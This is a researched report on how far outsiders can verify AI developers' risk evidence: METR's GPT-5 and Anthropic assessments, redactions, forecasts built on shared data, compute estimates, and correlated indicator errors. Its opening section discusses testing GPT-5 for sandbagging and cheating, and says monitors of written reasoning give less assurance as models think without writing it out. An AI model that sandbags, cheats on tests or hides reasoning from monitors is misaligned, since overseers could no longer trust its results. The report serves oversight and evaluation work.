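METR judged in 2025 that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. It relied partly on the automated review of GPT-5's reasoning that had also detected cheating. Separate experiments, described in METR's *Progress Report* (2025), gave it some reason to trust this method. Researchers gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to notice the clue's use.

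That result supports METR's verdict on GPT-5, but it covers only thinking that is too complex for a model to do without writing it out. In maths, at least, AISI's figures of 6 and 40 minutes suggest that newer models can do much more thinking without writing it out. The same check would therefore give less assurance about GPT-6 Astra, even if it found nothing suspicious. METR expected that extending its approach to more capable models would take considerable work. It also drew confidence from OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the test results could be misleading, and it had to rely on OpenAI for their accuracy.

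## Risk evidence that only the developer can supply

METR had to trust OpenAI's answers about how GPT-5 was built, and outsiders depend on AI developers for much other evidence of risk. Developers report test scores, which are more likely to be too high than too low, although anyone with access to the model can repeat a public test. Developers also decide who may use their newest models. Outsiders usually test older and weaker ones, so they tend to underestimate what a company's models can already do. Only the developer knows internal facts such as how much AI speeds up its staff and how often its models misbehave. The reported speedups tend to be too high. The main problem with incident reports is that developers choose which incidents to disclose, and outsiders can't tell an unreported incident from one that never happened.

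### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff at the company between August 12 and October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on training compute, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. Anthropic gave METR free tokens but no payment. METR relies on donations, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

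METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

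When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

A small error in the earlier scores would substantially change the estimated acceleration. The recent trend on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. Suppose the score for October 2025, where the two periods meet, was 3 points too low. Correcting it would raise the earlier rate to about 17 points a year and cut the following year's gain to 26. The recent rate would then be 1.5 times the earlier one, instead of 1.9 times.

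### What readers can check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information, and it used that right. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for them, explaining that the information could help other developers move faster. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

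Without this disclosure, readers might have thought METR relied only on the AECI. They now know that METR had other evidence, but not how strong it was. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different figure.

Readers can reanalyse the scores that METR published. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong redrew the chart in several ways, including one version with only public models. A jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fitted the data well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models' scores alone fit a single jump with no other change of pace, whereas the internal models' scores do not. Outsiders cannot run the internal models to confirm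 those scores.

Outside readers can check even less of the case that AI is causing the acceleration. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this judgement. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. There is therefore less public evidence for the 80% estimate than for the doubling, although the estimate matters more for predicting whether progress will keep accelerating.

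A committee of the British House of Commons wrote to Anthropic in November about the redactions in METR's report. In a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) declined to supply the unredacted report or the missing information. White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

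METR's access allowed it to challenge Anthropic's interpretation. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

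Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause, as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report (2026) had found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

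METR did more than relay Anthropic's view, but its main measurement still relied on Anthropic's scores. An evaluator inside a company can also correct a misleading summary more easily than it can find a record that nobody has shown it.

### One assessment behind several forecasts

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They named METR's assessment as their biggest source of evidence.

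They took it to mean that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI gives about the same figure, since 2^0.8 = 1.74. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

The update combined several methods:

| Method | Main input | Forecast arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolate recent progress | Recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
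| Extrapolate gains in labour | Self-reported speed-ups | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate automation | Anthropic's graph of how far AI automates its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate gains per index point | Capability index and estimated speed-ups | July or December 2027 |
| Filter the group's main model | METR's estimates for Anthropic | February 2027 |

All five dates fall within about a year and a half. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods used unrelated data. But the filtered model depends on METR's study of Anthropic, and the automation forecast depends on a graph that Anthropic published. If Anthropic is unusual among developers, or its figures are too high, both forecasts will be too early.

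The group's previous update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), used a broader set of inputs: METR's time horizons, the speed-up that AI gives programmers at leading companies, and revenue. METR measures time horizons by running the models itself, so that input does not depend on a developer's report in the same way.

In response to the same assessment, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks it much more likely that AI will soon automate AI research, and moderately more likely that progress will then accelerate further by itself. Cotra concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

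These writers also drew on one another. Cotra thanked Lifland and Kokotajlo for comments, and the AI Futures Project included a simple model by Davidson among its methods. Their revisions may all be right, but anyone who treats them as separate confirmations of rapid progress counts METR's assessment several times.

### How much faster the staff work

In another widely used figure, Anthropic reports that its employees merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody had audited the company's figures, which appeared days after it filed to go public.

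Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the code figure to estimate how much more research each person was doing. In the simplest version, a researcher's output rises by

U = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is 2.8. If AI needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and U falls to 2.1. Researchers may also be writing code that they would never have considered worth the effort before. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions. The calculation looks like a second opinion on Anthropic's productivity, but it starts from Anthropic's own number.

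Employees' estimates of their own gains are higher. The median in a March survey at Anthropic was a fourfold increase in output, and Cotra cites informal reports of about 12-fold by November. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that even the lower figure is very unlikely if it means that AI helps as much as making employees four times as fast at everything would. METR (2026) warns in the introduction to its own survey that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

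Cotra finds that the 12-fold figure fits METR's doubling surprisingly well. Training compute also contributes to progress, so a doubling driven by better software requires software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and the compute for experiments matter about equally, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or fourfold to ninefold. It must rise further as researchers use up the easy ideas, so Cotra estimates about a tenfold rise.

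The match only weakly confirms employees' estimates, because other reasonable assumptions give very different answers. Kwa cites a formula in which doubling research speed requires only a 3.5-fold gain in labour, so the same doubling could seem to confirm estimates of either 4 or 12.

These productivity figures are probably too high, but the trial of outside developers that METR (2026) reported in February gave a result that was too low, because 30% to 50% of the developers withheld some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. A company's incentives can also conflict, since a high figure may impress investors while a figure below 2 keeps the company under a safety threshold.

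### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A second developer has supplied evidence of faster progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, measured on code of its own that the models had not seen. Perplexity is another way of expressing the same quantity:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

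In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR used these data to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The factor of seven is not comparable with Anthropic's factor of two, because a given fall in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in ability.

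OpenAI released the record 12 days after the AI Futures Project's update, so the update did not rely on that release. The record is more independent than another forecast built on METR's Anthropic assessment would be, because it comes from a different company and uses a different measure. However, METR analysed both sets of data. Outsiders can repeat METR's arithmetic on OpenAI's figures, but they cannot measure the losses without the models and OpenAI's private code.

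This limitation would matter more if perplexity became a regulatory measure. In late November, OpenAI's leaders suggested using it to define agreed limits on AI. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), which gave the company's own figures and offered to collaborate. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limits based on it would also push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning after pretraining.

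### Reported scores that matched

Developers' benchmark scores have closely matched independent results in at least one direct comparison. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, on eight models and found no significant differences from the published scores. For example, GPT-5 scored 85.7% in OpenAI's report and 84.5% in Epoch AI's test. The corresponding scores for Grok 4 were 87.5% and 87%.

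Seven of the models had published scores that came from their developers. Six of these scores were higher than Epoch AI's, but the average difference across all seven was only 1.1 points, which could easily be chance. For any one model, the test could detect only differences of about 4 to 6 points or more. The comparison is therefore evidence against large exaggerations on this benchmark, but it could miss small ones.

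Epoch AI tested one model per developer, usually the best available, and all the models came out between 2023 and 2025. The result may not extend to benchmarks where scaffolds and token budgets have more effect. A match between Epoch AI's score and the developer's also confirms only that the developer reported its score accurately. If the questions had leaked into the training data, both scores would be too high by the same amount.

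### Models that outsiders cannot run

Epoch AI could make this comparison because it had access to the models. Companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them. If a company's best internal model is three months ahead of its best public one, and time horizons double every 3.6 months, the internal model's time horizon is about 1.8 times as long. An observer who tests only public models will underestimate the company's current ability, even if the tests are perfect.

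Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company and understand its systems about as well as it does. It still withholds some compute and training information from the public for commercial reasons, and other details because malicious people could use them.

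Such access depends on the company's consent. For an earlier pilot involving several companies, METR offered participants a "silent exit option". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's need for good working relationships with companies affected the design of the process. It also explains that some details supporting its main claims were removed without a note because METR judged them less relevant to its conclusions about risk. Readers may therefore be unaware of some omissions even when the evaluator has a right to disclose redactions.

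### When nobody reports an incident

Silence about incidents is harder to correct than an inflated score, because there is no figure to check. Suppose a developer has a 30% chance of a serious incident in any quarter and discloses 60% of the incidents it has. If it reports nothing, the chance that an incident occurred is

0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 0.15

An incident database, a news tracker and a safety index may all show zero incidents for that quarter. If all three rely on the developer's disclosures, the chance that an incident occurred is still 15%. If each had a 60% probability of discovering an incident independently, three zeros would reduce the chance that one occurred to less than 3%.

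Developers disclose some damaging information. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the company's August report more revealing than expected, with some alarming details that Anthropic did not have to publish, and considered it moderately good news, provided that Anthropic had not left out the worst without saying so. But incident counts are a poor way to compare companies unless the companies search and report in the same way, because one that reports ten incidents may have more incidents than one that reports two, or may only look harder and disclose more.

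Common standards would help, but *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not yet make structured safety claims that others can clearly verify or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedure without learning whether the procedure would have detected the danger.

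### Transparency scores and disclosure laws

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. In its 2025 edition, the average fell to 40 from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and how people use their models. Part of the fall may come from new requirements and companies added to the index. The index measures disclosure, not accuracy, so a developer could score well with figures that nobody has checked.

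The law now requires some disclosure, though often to officials rather than the public. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and to give regulators technical documentation on request. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents to the authorities.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. Officials can therefore check developers' scores independently. They may not be able to check unreleased models, because some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers testing them.

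California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, signed the same year, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

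California allows developers to redact trade secrets and security information from the documents they publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the original for five years. An investigator with legal powers might later obtain it, but the public, much like METR's readers, learns only that something is missing. None of these laws requires a developer to publish how much AI speeds up its research, so outsiders still rely on what companies volunteer and what evaluators are allowed to repeat about it.

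## Compute and cost trends built on a few shared datasets

Developers rarely disclose how much computing power they used to train their best models, so outsiders have to estimate it. Many of the best-known estimates come from one database, which Epoch AI maintains. Our World in Data, Stanford University's AI Index, the International AI Safety Report and the EU's guidance on its AI Act all draw on Epoch AI's work. When these publications show the same trend, they provide little more evidence than one of them would alone. The growth rate is more reliable than the individual estimates, because a wrong assumption that shifts every year's estimates by the same factor doesn't change it. The shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning is a bigger problem, because the estimates may leave out more compute each year.

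Input indicators measure the resources that go into AI. The main ones are training compute, cost, the stock of AI chips, the amount of training data and algorithmic efficiency, which is the performance developers get from a given amount of compute. These indicators seem independent of benchmark scores because a leaked test question can distort a score but doesn't change how many chips a company used. A rise in both inputs and scores therefore looks like two separate kinds of evidence.

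### Estimating compute that nobody has disclosed

One method counts arithmetic operations. If a model has N parameters and its developer trains it on D tokens, then

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the estimate is therefore 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and the estimate counts only that part. If this model used 20 billion parameters per token, the estimate would be one-tenth as large.

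The other main method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's maximum speed that a training run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another. In Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, the worked example is ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. Its developer reported about 2,500 days of work by a V100 chip, which can do up to 125 trillion operations a second, but did not report the utilization. Epoch AI assumed 30%:

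2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × (1.25 × 10¹⁴) × 0.30 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

At 45% utilization, the estimate would be 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, half as much again as at 30%. The same change would raise every estimate made this way by half. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as the usual range for large training runs. In *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend 30% for language models and 40% for others, but say they are uncertain which rate is best. If twenty models all ran at 45% and an analyst assumed 30%, all twenty estimates would be a third too low, and averaging them would not reduce the error.

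An analyst who sets utilization too low will underestimate compute when starting from hardware, but overestimate cost when starting from a known amount of compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate cost by dividing a model's compute by the chips' effective speed to get chip-hours, then multiplying by a rental price. On the H800 chips they assume, 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 9.4 million chip-hours at 30% utilization and cost $19 million at $2 an hour. At 45% utilization, it would cost $12.5 million.

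### Compute estimates based on benchmark scores

When a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute a model with a given score probably needed. Epoch AI advises analysts to exclude these estimates from studies of how scores depend on compute. If a tight token budget lowers a new model's scores, the compute estimate will also be too low, and the two indicators will agree because they share an error.

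This dependence is easy to miss in later publications. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, says that analysts can estimate training compute "independently" now that leading developers no longer disclose parameter counts. It adds in a footnote that benchmark scores sometimes serve as a proxy. The United Nations University repeats the finding on a web page summarising the trend, which refers to "independently estimated training compute".

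### Where the estimates reappear

Epoch AI's *AI Models* describes a free database of more than 3,500 models, which began as the data for a single study. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* charts part of the database. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites Epoch AI's researchers on growth in all three factors that it calls the drivers of progress. The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites Epoch AI on cost.

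| Publication | Figures from Epoch AI or its researchers |
|---|---|
| Our World in Data | Training compute, parameters and training data for each model |
| Stanford HAI | Number of notable models, training compute, chip stock, data-centre power |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Annual growth in compute (5 times), efficiency (2 to 6 times) and data (2.5 times) |
| European Commission | Cost of training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP (tens of millions of euros) |

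Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP may pose systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. The Commission's citation concerns only the cost, so it does not show that the threshold came from Epoch AI's data. But *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) advised the Commission on how to measure compute and apply the threshold. Two of its four authors, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla, had also written the guide that recommends 30% utilization, and the study describes the same two methods.

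Forecasts also use the data. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* describes *AI in 2030*, a study for Google DeepMind that extrapolates trends in compute, power and data. The *International AI Safety Report* gives two projections for 2030, a 125-fold and a roughly 3,000-fold increase in training compute. Both correspond to the same fivefold annual growth, over three years for the first and about five for the second.

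Publications that copy compute figures from one database also copy its individual errors. If Epoch AI had entered one model's compute ten times too high, the error would appear in every chart that included the model. Four teams that each measured compute independently would still share some assumptions, but they would make their own mistakes.

The AI Index's chip data appear to contain an error of this kind. Its chart shows the world's stock of AI chips growing by 3.9 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) in the third quarter of 2025 but by only 0.5 million in the fourth. The likely reason is that manufacturers had not yet reported all their sales when Stanford HAI took the data. If the fourth quarter had matched the third, the stock would have been about 20.4 million instead of the published 17.1 million. UNU's page repeats the 17.1 million, so it is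 not independent evidence for the figure.

### Errors in level and errors in slope

Epoch AI gives the uncertainty of its estimates as 90% confidence intervals. An estimate labeled "confident" should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, one labeled "likely" within a factor of 10, and one labeled "speculative" within a factor of about 31. The GPT-4 estimate is labeled "speculative" because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training.

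These ranges are wide, but errors specific to one model tend to cancel in a trend over many models. Shared errors remain, and their effect depends on whether they change over time. In this example, true compute grows fivefold a year. One analyst assumes 30% utilization when it is always 45%. Another counts only pretraining, while reinforcement learning's share of the compute rises from 0% to 5%, 20% and then 50%.

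| Year | True compute | Utilization too low | Reinforcement learning left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.3 | 4.75 |
| 3 | 25 | 16.7 | 20 |
| 4 | 125 | 83.3 | 62.5 |
| Average annual growth | 5 times | 5 times | 4 times |

The first analyst measures the growth rate correctly but gets every level wrong. The second starts with the correct level, but by the last year measures growth of only 3.1 times.

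A level error still matters for a fixed legal threshold. If an analyst assumes 30% utilization and estimates that a model used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but utilization was really 45%, the model used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and is above the EU's threshold. When compute grows fivefold a year, an error of this size moves the date at which a trend crosses a threshold by about three months, and an error of a factor of 10 moves it by 17 months. Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A bias that affected every model equally would not change which models those are.

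Utilization could also distort the trend if it rose over time while estimates kept assuming the same value. Epoch AI looked for such a rise in frontier models released since 2018 and found weak evidence of one, but left it out of its main analysis because the data were poor and the effect small. Leaving it out should make little difference. If utilization had risen from 30% to 45% over six years and every estimate had assumed 30%, measured growth of 5 times a year would mean true growth of about 5.35 times.

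### Reinforcement learning and inference

The move away from pretraining could have a much larger effect. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a millionfold increase in pretraining between GPT-1 and GPT-4, followed by little further growth as developers turned to reinforcement learning. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from later training. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but does better on a range of benchmarks. That compute estimate also comes from Epoch AI.

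Reinforcement learning affects the two estimation methods in opposite ways. It has the model generate many attempts at a task, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilization for pretraining on H800 chips. For reinforcement learning, they give 5% to 20% in their text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, which suggests how uncertain the figure is.

Suppose a developer spends half its chip time on pretraining at 40% utilization and half on reinforcement learning at 10%, for an average of 25%. An analyst who starts from the hardware and assumes 40% throughout will overestimate compute by 60%. Another who applies the 6 × N × D formula to the pretraining tokens alone will miss the reinforcement learning and underestimate compute by 20%. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two methods to verify the compute that developers declare, and a twofold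 gap like this would reveal the problem. Outsiders can seldom make the comparison because it requires details of the hardware, the model and the data.

Descriptions of the database differ on what the main compute figure includes. Epoch AI's guide puts fine-tuning in a separate column, while the description reproduced by Our World in Data defines the figure as pretraining plus fine-tuning. A copy of the field list published by DataHub (2026) has a separate column for post-training compute. A user who downloads only the main column may not know whether it includes reinforcement learning.

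Missing compute also makes algorithms look more efficient than they are. If a new model matches an older one with half the recorded compute, analysts will conclude that efficiency has doubled, even if unrecorded reinforcement learning made up the difference.

None of these figures includes inference, the running of trained models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives a single growth rate of 5x a year for frontier training compute since 2020. Yet the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. A capability forecast based only on the training compute trend would have missed the faster pace. Erben and colleagues likewise conclude that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened.

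Counting arithmetic operations also understates what newer chips can do for agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

Analysts cannot correct for all this with a fixed annual adjustment. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply to Ord, argues that data on reinforcement learning are thin and that its efficiency has probably improved a lot since o1 and o3. Pretraining may also be regaining importance. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has fixed its pretraining problems, and METR's analysis of the loss figures OpenAI published in November also points to faster pretraining progress.

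### Checks from accounts, chip sales and power

Company accounts provide one outside check. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending on research compute when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared this spending with the estimated cost of the companies' final training runs, mostly using Epoch AI's database. The final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's research compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's. For OpenAI in 2024, the figure was 9.6%, but Epoch AI had also estimated OpenAI's total research compute spending.

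The comparison rules out only large underestimates. Final runs cannot cost more than the whole research budget, but MiniMax's estimates could be four times too low, and Z.ai's eight times, without the true costs exceeding that budget. The accounts also wouldn't show whether the estimates were too high. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and estimates for that model range from $5 million to $51 million.

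Denain and Wu allow for shared error. In each of 50,000 simulations, they apply one utilization rate and one chip price to all the models, so errors in these assumptions do not average out in the total.

Companies' total compute spending is a rough check on the growth rate of training costs. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, and that compute spending grows by a factor of about 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI. The similar rates are encouraging, but the companies' totals include inference and cover fewer years.

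Chip sales data rely on different raw evidence, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* lists as earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and news coverage. The series may have its own error in its growth rate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from 2023 and other designers only from 2024, and adding companies partway through can make growth look faster than it was.

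Epoch AI reports that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Training compute can grow faster than this if the largest runs last longer or take a larger share of the world's chips. If training compute grew fivefold a year and a larger share made up the whole difference, that share would double every year, and a run that used 2% of the world's chips would need 64% five years later. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute for all purposes at the end of 2025. The chip data are therefore compatible with the past trend, but five more years of fivefold annual growth would probably require faster chip production or much longer runs. *AI in 2030*, however, finds that the obstacles to continued growth can probably be overcome.

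The AI Index estimates data-centre power by multiplying the rated power of the chips sold (11.8 gigawatts) by about 2.5 to allow for cooling and other equipment. Any error in the chip count therefore carries over into the resulting figure of 29.6 gigawatts, so that figure is not an independent check on the count. Metered electricity use would be independent evidence. The customs records that Epoch AI began using in October 2026 to estimate countries' shares of AI chips are also independent evidence, although the same organisation interprets them.

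### What a common database gains

A shared database makes models comparable by applying the same counting rules to all of them. Epoch AI, for example, counts a combined multiplication and addition as two operations for every model and does not adjust for the precision of the numbers. If publications chose their own rules, their charts would differ for reasons unrelated to AI. Independent teams might not reduce the shared error much if they applied the same 30% assumption to the same company announcements.

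Users can also inspect the notes on each entry and report mistakes. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the confidence labels became 90% intervals in June 2024, and that a formula for power draw changed in May 2025 to suit older data centres. In April 2026, Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) mentioned only "some uncertainty". By December, Our World in Data's newer chart distinguished reported figures from estimates and explained the three confidence levels, but still used one colour for every kind of estimate, including those based on benchmarks.

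Corrections to Epoch AI's model database reach readers at different times because other publishers copy it on different dates. Stanford HAI copied it on February 12, 2026, and Our World in Data copied it on November 26. Epoch AI keeps adding older models, so the drop reported in the AI Index, from 98 notable models in 2024 to 95 in 2025, could disappear in a later copy.

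## How much to discount indicators that agree

Charts copied from one database should count as roughly one source, but most sets of indicators share only part of their error. A standard formula converts the correlation between their errors into an equivalent number of independent indicators. If the errors correlate at 0.5, ten indicators count as about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them counts as more than 2. Alarms that either fire or stay silent can require an even larger discount, to the point where six alarms are weaker evidence of danger than one. But nobody has measured the error correlation for AI indicators in general, and an analyst who overestimates it may dismiss a real warning.

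### The average of indicators with a shared error

Each indicator's reading is the true level T plus the shared error B and an individual error eᵢ. Averaging n readings leaves B unchanged but divides the variance of the individual errors, σ²(e), by n if they are independent. The error of the average therefore has variance

σ²(B) + σ²(e)/n

Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two indicators. Those errors have only B in common, so

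r = σ²(B) / [σ²(B) + σ²(e)]

If s² is the variance of a single indicator's whole error, the shared part is rs² and the individual part is (1 − r)s². The error of the average then has variance s²[r + (1 − r)/n]. An average of m independent indicators would have an error variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of indicators:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

This formula comes from survey sampling and often carries the name of the statistician Leslie Kish.

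| Error correlation (r) | 2 indicators | 5 indicators | 10 indicators | 100 indicators | Limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied how much a decision-maker learns from sources with related errors, mainly when those errors are normally distributed. They found that the upper limits on precision "tend to be remarkably low" and that the value of additional sources can fall quickly. Even unlimited sources of this kind can be worth much less than perfect information.

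### Why score correlations give the wrong discount

This effective number differs from the participation ratio that Sha and Zhao applied to leaderboard scores. Their ratio depends on r² instead of r and, more importantly, uses the correlation between scores, whereas r here is the correlation between errors.

The formula requires the correlation between the indicators' errors. Their scores also correlate because some models really are better than others. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but attributes the main pattern in its data to models improving on many benchmarks at once. Using 0.73 in the formula would therefore be a mistake, and would make 41 benchmarks equivalent to only 1.4 independent ones. Suppose that, across a group of models, the true level has variance 6, the shared error 1 and each individual error 3. The scores then correlate at (6 + 1)/10 =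 0.7, but the errors correlate at only 1/4 = 0.25. Ten such indicators are equivalent to 3.1 independent ones, whereas using the score correlation would give 1.4.

If the shared error is unrelated to the true level, the correlation between scores is an upper limit on r, the correlation between errors. A token limit can make r exceed the score correlation because it takes more points off stronger models. Suppose the true level has a standard deviation of 3 and the shared error has a standard deviation of 2 in exactly the opposite direction. The two partly cancel, leaving a common variance of 1. If each indicator's individual error also has a variance of 1, the scores correlate at 0.5 while the errors correlate at 0.8.

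Correlations across models also don't reveal an error that is the same for every model. If a flawed setup takes 20 points off every score, the averages fall but the correlations stay the same. The variance of B in the formula therefore has to reflect the analyst's uncertainty about the shared error, including any part that is constant across models.

### Error correlations among AI judges

Researchers have measured error correlations for AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. Judges are easier to study than most indicators because people can supply trusted answers that reveal each judge's mistakes.

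In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges which of two responses was better. Their main panel had ten judges, made by giving five openly available models two styles of prompt each. Across 1,133 pairs of responses, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. This estimate depends heavily on the formula used. If every pair of judges had that same correlation, the participation ratio, another way to estimate the effective number of judges, would be 7.2.

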